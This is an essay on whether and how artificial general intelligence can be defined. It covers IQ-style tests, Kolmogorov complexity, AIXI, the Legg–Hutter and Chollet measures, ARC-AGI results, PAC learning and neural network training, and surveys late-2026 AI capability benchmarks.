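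People can have uneven profiles too. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could hardly form lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. The test barely measured the ability to form such memories, which counts for a tenth of the AGI score. It would be odd to conclude that Molaison lacked general intelligence, but he could not have done most jobs without help. The disagreement over the imaginary machine is similar, and more careful testing would not end it, because the frameworks define the word differently.

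### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

An intelligence test is a small sample of tasks, and psychologists use it because people who do well on the sample usually do well on many other tasks. That link might not hold for machines. For example, most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who can repeat more tend to do somewhat better on reasoning tests. A calculator can store more than seven digits but cannot reason.

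Language models show something like Spearman's pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the test scores of 591 models. But the explanation may differ from the one for people. Models trained with more computing power tend to be better at everything, so much of the factor may reflect how much training each model had.

Machines also take the tests under different conditions. A language model receives text already split into tokens and does not have to see it. Burnell and colleagues regard this as an easier form of reading, but the splitting also helps explain why models have had trouble with spelling. Tools are a harder problem, because a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has not shown that it remembers the date. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would rather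 test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools, although they admit that this can make it less clear what a memory test measures.

Instructions can matter as much as tools, as the Turing test results with and without a persona show. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not specify whether a system that shows an ability only when prompted counts as having it. People do most of their work without anyone telling them which ability to use, so two graders could reasonably disagree about the same model.

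### Moving the goalposts

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Researchers call this the AI effect. In the usual example, many people thought chess required real intelligence until computers became good at it, then said it was only calculation. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games may have made a similar shift, since few of them tried to identify the human by asking the questions about chess and arithmetic that Turing had imagined.

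Critics are sometimes justified in dropping a test of intelligence after a machine passes it. Early researchers chose chess partly because they expected that a program able to play it well would have to think in ways that were useful elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, since it could do almost nothing except play chess. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence for that reason were correcting a mistake about the evidence. Critics don't have this justification if they agree in advance that a result would count as intelligence and then reject it only because a machine achieved it.

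Writing the list down beforehand makes it easier to tell these cases apart. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this as a strength of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because nobody can narrow its list of ten abilities after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. The fixed list also prevents critics from quietly adding an ability when a model passes, or companies from quietly dropping one when their model fails. This protection is partial, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tasks and weights themselves, with existing AI systems in mind.

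## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Anyone who lists the abilities that make up intelligence has to decide which ones to include and how much each should count. Some mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for a definition, based on the theory of computation, that leaves less to judgement. If someone could use such a definition to build an AI, it would count against premise 3, as a good enough test would.

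### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a million characters, but a program of a few dozen characters can print it. The first million digits of pi look random, yet a short program can calculate them. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin tosses. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

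An object's complexity, the length of its shortest program, depends on the computer, because a job that takes one instruction on one machine may take many on another. But a programmer can write a translator that lets the second machine run the first machine's programs. If the translator is 2,000 bits long, an object's complexity on the second machine is at most 2,000 bits greater than on the first. That difference hardly matters for a gigabyte of data but is large for an object whose shortest program is 10 bits long.

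No program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits, and stop. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. (If the second program were longer than a million bits, a larger number would do.) Ordinary compression software can give an upper limit on a string's complexity, but in general nobody can be sure that a shorter program doesn't exist.

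### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth summer project, published a general method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence:

1. Consider every program that a chosen universal computer can run.
2. Discard the programs whose output does not begin with the symbols seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
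4. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the programs that print it, and turn the totals into probabilities.

Suppose only two programs fit the data. A 10-bit program prints 1 next, and a 12-bit program prints 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the method gives 1 a probability of 80%. If the next symbol is 0, the method discards the 10-bit program. The method is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, but it also keeps the more complicated explanations in case they are right.

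Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's expected total error is limited on any source of 0s and 1s whose probabilities a program can calculate. The error at each step is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the true one. Even over an endless sequence, the expected total of these errors is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total stays below 350, so the errors must eventually become very small. Unlike the guarantees that Landgrebe and Smith criticised, this one also covers a source that changes, as long as some program describes how it changes. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because that would require solving the halting problem.

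### AIXI, an ideal agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with planning to define an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far in response to its actions, and weights the programs as Solomonoff did. For each possible next action, it calculates the weighted average of future reward across those programs, assuming it keeps choosing as well as possible. It then takes the action with the highest average.

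Suppose a lever has paid one coin on each of three pulls. A 10-bit program describes a world where the lever always pays, and a 15-bit program describes one where it stops after three pulls. The 10-bit program has 32 times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, AIXI's expected payout from the next pull would be about 0.97 coins. AIXI might still try a different lever, because the result could help it get more reward later.

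AIXI has an exact definition that fits on one line, but nobody can run it, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff's method. The definition also doesn't specify where the rewards come from. Somebody has to decide what to reward an agent for, and this can be as hard as formally defining any other human ability.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same mathematics to give every possible agent a score. This turned their one-sentence definition, about achieving goals in many environments, into a formula:

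Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter scale it to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all computable environments.
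- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, because it maximises this very sum.

Here is a toy version with three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
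| 2 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A's score is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.03125 + 0.2 × 0.00098, or about 0.119. Agent B's is about 0.092. A scores higher because it does better in the simplest environment, even though B does much better in the other two. Environment 3 can add no more than 0.001 to either agent's score.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the full measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The simpler environments still make a varied test, since there are up to about 10^30 programs of 100 bits or fewer. But even the rules of chess probably need more than 100 bits on most computers, and an office job certainly does.

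*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Two explanations can fit all the available data and still recommend different actions, and being easier to write down does not make the shorter one true.

### Choosing a different computer

Complexity depends on the reference computer, the computer chosen to measure the programs. Suppose that on another computer environment 1 takes 5 bits and environment 2 takes 3, the reverse of before. The agents and their rewards are unchanged, but A's score falls to about 0.053 and B's rises to about 0.129, so B now ranks as the more intelligent agent.

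In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference computer can keep AIXI from ever acting. Suppose an engineer designs a reference computer on which the shortest programs describe worlds that give an agent a modest reward as long as it does nothing, but never reward it again once it acts. If AIXI uses this computer to weight its programs, it will expect to be in one of these worlds and do nothing, so it will never find out that the punishment doesn't exist.

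Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a bad choice of computer because it sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, and that symbol rules out the programs that predicted it wrongly. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its mistaken beliefs can last forever.

Leike and Hutter proved similar results for the intelligence measure. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score as close as desired to the maximum if the reference computer is chosen to suit it. An AIXI based on one computer can also score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Requiring a simple, natural computer may not solve this, because nobody has agreed on which computers are natural, and in the toy case a difference of two bits was enough to change the winner.

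### Tests that can actually be run

Even after choosing a computer, nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and covers infinitely many environments. One workaround is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin measured a program's complexity as its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. Levin's measure is computable because a search can stop any program that has run too long.

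In the late 1990s the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built the C-test, an intelligence test based on Levin's idea. It asks people to continue series of letters, and the difficulty of each series comes from the complexity of its pattern. The series "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has difficulty 9. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with g and has difficulty 12, because its letters alternate between the sequences a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. When Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people, they did worse on the series with higher calculated complexity, and those who scored well also tended to score well on an ordinary IQ test.

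The theory can predict which puzzles people find hard without any data about people. It is less clear that such puzzles measure general ability in a machine. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests but could do almost nothing else.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested artificial agents in environments that were random programs written in a very small programming language. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so a plain average over the sample gives simple environments extra weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. Legg and Veness also ran each program with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

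The ranking was roughly what the theory's supporters would expect. A simplified version of AIXI did best, several standard learning methods came below it, and an agent that mostly repeated whichever action had worked best so far did worse. This is some evidence that the test works, but it isn't very strong, because the test and the winner come from the same theory.

### Chollet on the cost of learning a skill

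In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can make a system very good at a game by building in knowledge of the game or by giving it millions of practice rounds. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, one task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

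skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning. The difficulty of generalising is how much of the solution goes beyond what is needed to handle the training examples. Chollet expressed all three with Kolmogorov complexity and averaged the result over a chosen range of tasks.

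For example, suppose two systems fully master a task whose difficulty is 0.6, and both begin with prior knowledge of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2, its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. If the other needs 0.5, its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. Their skill is the same, but the system that learned from less experience counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

According to the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), learning skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence, but probably not everything people mean by the word. Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is not computable, and he did not try to calculate it. Instead, he made a set of puzzles guided by the same ideas.

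### The ARC-AGI tests

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as filling every closed loop with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get the whole answer right. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the puzzles use only ideas that people learn very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

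ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which often have to be combined. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they play it. A system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people on average across all the private games.

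The AI scores in this table come from *Results* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. *Results* covers models up to 20 November 2026. The human results for the two grid tests come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest.

| Test | People | Best AI score | Cost of particular results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% for two people on the private tasks | 98.5%, a tie between ten entries | 75.7% within a $10,000 limit (2024) |
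| ARC-AGI-2 | at least two people solved every task | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 | 91.25% on a budget of about $0.42 a task (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | people can solve every game | 100%, GPT-6.2 | 99.9% for $18,817 (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

The human figures describe what people can do, and a typical person scores lower. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to people online, who averaged about 64% on the harder set.

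Scores on each test rose slowly at first and then very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. On ARC-AGI-2, the best result ARC Prize listed in mid-2025 was 8.6%, at $1.93 a task. That year's contest winner reached 24% at $0.20 a task.

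Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, the figure shown in the table. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. About six months later, in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions.

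Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score to the harness. Faisal reports that Astra still scores 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the other, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score at 81.2%. But a harness that only helps a model remember its own work doesn't give it a strategy for winning, and people playing the games also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Chollet's definition applies to whole systems, and a model with a good memory is a more capable system than the same model without one.

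A larger problem is that the tests cover only part of Chollet's formula. Action efficiency counts the moves a model makes in a new game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice it went through beforehand. Because the puzzles are new, the model cannot recall the answers, but nobody has measured how much its training prepared it for puzzles of this kind. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can learn a new game in very few moves, but not that all its learning, including its training, was as efficient as a person's.

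Some small systems come closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using about a thousand puzzles and no other data. It scored 44% on the public tasks, far below the best language models, but by Chollet's formula it might rank higher than some of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency.

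*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the concern that the tests measure skill at one kind of puzzle. ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, because its games are limited in size and always respond to the same move in the same way. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### What a builder can do with a definition

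All these definitions rank agents that already exist. Legg and Hutter's formula would show which of two agents is better, if anyone could calculate it, but it doesn't explain how to build a better one. AIXI is closer to a design because it specifies exactly how to choose each action, but it requires infinite computation. Premise 1 of the waiting argument assumes that an exact specification is what builders lack. They have had one for an ideal agent since 2000, but the main difficulty remained finding a program that does something similar on a real computer.

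Some researchers did start from the definition and look for such a program. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a working approximation of AIXI. It considers a restricted family of prediction rules instead of all programs, and samples possible futures instead of examining every one. The same program learned to play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a cut-down version of Pac-Man, starting with no knowledge of the games' rules. This was a success for the theory, but the approach has not scaled to anything like the range of today's language models.

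Case and Danger also used the link between simplicity and prediction directly in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system, AlexNot, searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples and contains no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each.

Language models have a looser connection with Solomonoff's method. Anyone who can predict text can also compress it. If a predictor gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, a compression program can store that word in one bit, and at a probability of 1/8 it needs three. Developers train language models to give the correct next word a high probability (see "Learning from examples instead of writing a specification"), so they are also training them to compress. Grégoire Delétang, Hutter and colleagues showed in 2023 that Chinchilla,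 a model trained mostly on text, could compress small pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for the common image format PNG. (The comparison leaves out the size of the model itself, which is far larger than any space it saved.)

Training a single network is still very different from weighing every possible program, and it does not require calculating a Kolmogorov complexity. The theory may have helped some developers decide what to try. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used Kolmogorov complexity in a 2023 lecture to explain why a network should learn something useful from predicting unlabelled data. This guidance is general and leaves nearly all the design open.

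Chollet's definition has influenced builders mainly through the puzzles, which gave them a target and a quick way to check whether a change had helped. More than 8,000 teams entered the 2026 contests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard after twelve hours on four graphics processors. It started from a freely available language model. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked and revised their answers. To fit the model onto the hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored its weights less precisely. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices, and none of them follows from a formula for intelligence.

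## Learning from examples instead of writing a specification

Premise 1 of the waiting argument is that a builder must specify an ability exactly before a machine can have it. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) set out a mathematical theory of how a machine could acquire an ability without such a specification. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it "by any means other than explicit programming". One of his examples was recognising a table, which is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and he thought skills of this kind would be especially useful for machines to learn.

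In Valiant's theory, the learner must learn a concept, such as "elephant", that is true of some things and false of others. It receives random examples, each kind appearing as often as it does in nature, and may also be able to ask an expert whether a particular case counts. The teacher can't give the learner the program, even in encoded form. After a feasible number of steps, the learner must produce a program that very probably agrees with the concept on nearly all the cases it will meet. Computer scientists now call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

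The program only has to agree with the teacher's on natural inputs, so Valiant concluded that "descriptions of all possible worlds are not necessary". This removes most of the difficulty with the handwritten 3, because a learner can ignore the images that look like static, which make up nearly all of the 10^236 rows in its truth table.

### How many examples are enough

A simple formula from a few years later gives a number of examples that is always enough. Slides from the University of Wisconsin credit it to *Occam's razor* (1987), a paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues:

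m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of examples.
- H is the set of rules the learner can choose from, and |H| is how many there are.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable error rate on new cases.
- δ (delta) is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that, because the examples happened to be misleading.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of cases wrong. A bad rule's chance of getting one random example right is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of getting all m right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A rule with an error rate of 1% has about one chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 examples right. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

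Suppose a rule for recognising a 3 can be written in a million bits, about the size of a small photograph. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 693,000. For a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and the formula gives about 69 million examples. Nobody could collect 10^236 examples, but companies have collected datasets larger than 69 million.

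This is possible because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Adding one bit to the length of the rule doubles the number of candidates but adds only about 69 examples. Cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 920. Greater accuracy requires more, since halving the error rate doubles the number of examples. If the learner had to consider every possible truth table, though, it would need more examples under the formula than the table has rows. Learning is much easier than filling in the table only because a short rule exists.

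*Lecture-06*, from the Indian Institute of Science, lists the formula's assumptions. The examples must be independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the cases the rule will later be applied to. Some rule in H must be exactly right, and the learner must find a rule that fits every example. Real handwriting breaks these assumptions, since people disagree about some scrawls and write differently in different countries. Slides from Harvey Mudd College extend the result to rules that fit imperfectly and to infinite sets of rules. But the guarantee still no longer holds if the new cases come from a different distribution, as Landgrebe and Smith pointed out.

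The formula also doesn't provide a way to find a rule that fits. Trying 2^1,000,000 candidates is infeasible, and Valiant showed that in some cases there is probably no fast method. For example, a secure cipher is easy to compute with the key, but nobody can learn to imitate it from examples in a practical amount of time. Valiant proved that machines can learn three restricted families of logical formulas, and suspected that a teacher might have to break harder concepts into simpler ones and teach them in order. Neural networks have needed much less of this help than he suspected, though no theorem guarantees this.

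In practice, learning often takes far fewer examples than the formula gives. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 weights that learned to recognize the ten handwritten digits from 60,000 images and got fewer than 1% of new ones wrong. At 32 bits a weight, the formula gives about 133 million images. The number is so high because the formula has to cover the worst concept and the most misleading mixture of examples, and handwriting is much easier to learn than that. LeCun had also built in the assumption that a stroke looks the same wherever it appears in the image. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes PAC bounds as loose, but thinks they help explain why networks often do better on new cases after training on more data.

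### Training a network step by step

A network that recognises 3s takes in 784 pixel values and gives a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the image shows a 3. Training goes like this:

1. Set all the weights to small random numbers. The network's answers are now close to guesses.
2. Feed in an image whose correct label somebody has supplied, and calculate the output.
3. Calculate the loss, which is a number that is high when the answer is bad. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label.
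4. For each weight, work out how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together these rates of change are the gradient. A procedure called backpropagation calculates all of them in one pass from the output back to the input.
5. Change every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The rule is: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.
6. Repeat with other images, often millions of times. Then test the network on images that it did not see in training.

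Here is one update for a network with a single unit and two pixels. Both pixels are 1, and the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is 0. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), turns this into a probability of 0.5 that the image is a 3. The image is a 3, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The gradient for each weight is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.55 and −0.45, the sum becomes 0.1, the probability rises to 0.525 and the loss falls to 0.644.

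The programmer never had to describe what a 3 looks like. Training used the labels to adjust the weights, and the same few lines of code would have worked just as well for a 7 or a photograph of a cat.

### Predicting the next word

The digit network needs people to label its images. A large language model mostly does not need labels in its first and longest stage of training, because the next word of any text is already there to check the prediction against. For a text of T words, w₁ to w_T, the loss is:

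L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The expression after the sum sign is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, given all the words before it. (Real models predict tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) Suppose the text reads "the capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, that word adds −1.39 to the sum. If the probability was 0.9, it adds −0.11.

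A model that knows the capital of France will predict this text better, and one that can add will do better on a page of sums. So training tends to produce such abilities even though the formula does not mention France, grammar or arithmetic. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

### What people write and what training finds

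The builders of a language model choose its architecture (how the units are arranged and connected), its loss, its optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights) and its data. Training finds the weights. The first three choices take little code. On his blog, the programmer Willison lists nanoGPT, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has about 600 lines. It can train a copy of the smallest version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Choosing and cleaning the data and getting thousands of chips to work together on a large model are much bigger jobs, but neither involves writing rules for conversation.

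Karpathy compares training to a search in which people specify an objective and the computer looks through possible programs for one that does well on it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says this produces programs that people "could never hope to write by hand".

The loss and the data are an exact specification, as a defender of premise 1 might point out, but they specify what training should minimise, not the ability that the builder wants. Two networks with the same loss can behave differently, and nobody could work out from the formula how a good conversation goes. This defence also leaves premise 3 with no role in the argument, because the builders got their data by collecting what people had written, without having to find out how anyone's brain had produced it.

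### A circuit that its maker could not explain

People had used this kind of search in hardware as well as software before neural networks became popular. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, whose gates and wiring could be reconfigured by loading any string of bits. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Setting up those cells took 1,800 bits, so there were about 10^542 possible configurations.

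He started with 50 random strings and scored each one by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next generation, which he made by mixing the parents' bits and flipping a few at random. After about 5,000 generations, or some 250,000 tests, he had a circuit that distinguished the two tones.

Thompson did not know how the circuit worked. Only 32 of the cells seemed to matter, and a few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he disabled them. They may have affected the other cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He and Paul Layzell explained part of how the circuit worked, but long after it was working.

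The example counts against premise 1, since Thompson needed only a score. It also shows a drawback of this method, because the circuit was reliable only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range of temperatures during its evolution. Thompson's score didn't measure performance at other temperatures, so the search didn't select for circuits that could cope with them.

### The bitter lesson

In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computing power, namely search and learning, had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had put their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler programs that used more computation then overtook them. Sutton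 called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover such contents. If he is right, trying to write a specification of intelligence has probably delayed AI more than lacking one has.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that networks for recognising images work well partly because people designed them to detect an object wherever it appears in the picture. In his view, human ingenuity had just moved into the design of the network. ("What AI has taken from neuroscience" covers that design's history in brain research.) Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected that more computing power doesn't help where there is little data, and that people then have to supply some knowledge of the problem. Sutton himself doubted in 2025 that language models would be the best long-run example of his lesson, because they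 depend on a limited supply of human writing.

I find Brooks and Welling persuasive about how much people still contribute, but that does not rescue premise 1.

A designer needs to know something about pictures to assume that objects can appear anywhere in them, but far less than they would need to describe exactly how to recognise a cat.

Some measurements support Sutton. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. Nguyen notes that such scaling laws have held across many orders of magnitude, so developers can predict the final loss of a large training run before they pay for it. The laws are much less reliable for predicting which abilities will appear.

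### What trained systems can do in late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

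The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted it.

Alpöge's expertise mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he guided Claude repeatedly over several months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Torres also reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the checks establish that it works but don't explain why. Mathematicians are now in something like Thompson's position. They have a result that does what they wanted, and understanding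 why it works will take years.

The evaluation group METR tests models on more ordinary work and measures their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011 that AI research showed no sign of exponential improvement, but on this measure it now does.

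The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also seem to be shorter on messy real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal data from two AI companies, using horizons at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as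 long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is closer to real work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

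### What still has to be specified

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. One common method makes the two successful attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75 (1 minus the average), and the six others less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Karpathy, in another passage on Willison's blog (2025), describes how models trained like this on mathematics and code learned to break problems into intermediate steps, though nobody had written a procedure for doing so.

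Karpathy says this kind of practice requires that the model can start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes him as saying that ordinary software easily automates "what you can specify" and the new kind easily automates "what you can verify". Verifying a result is often much easier than specifying how to produce it. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence, and a proof checker can grade any attempt to prove it, but for 167 years nobody could say how to prove it.

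So a weaker version of premise 1 still holds. Builders need some way to tell better answers from worse ones, even though they don't need to describe how to do the task or what every good answer looks like. A proof is easy to judge, but a choice of research topic is hard to judge because it may take years to produce results.

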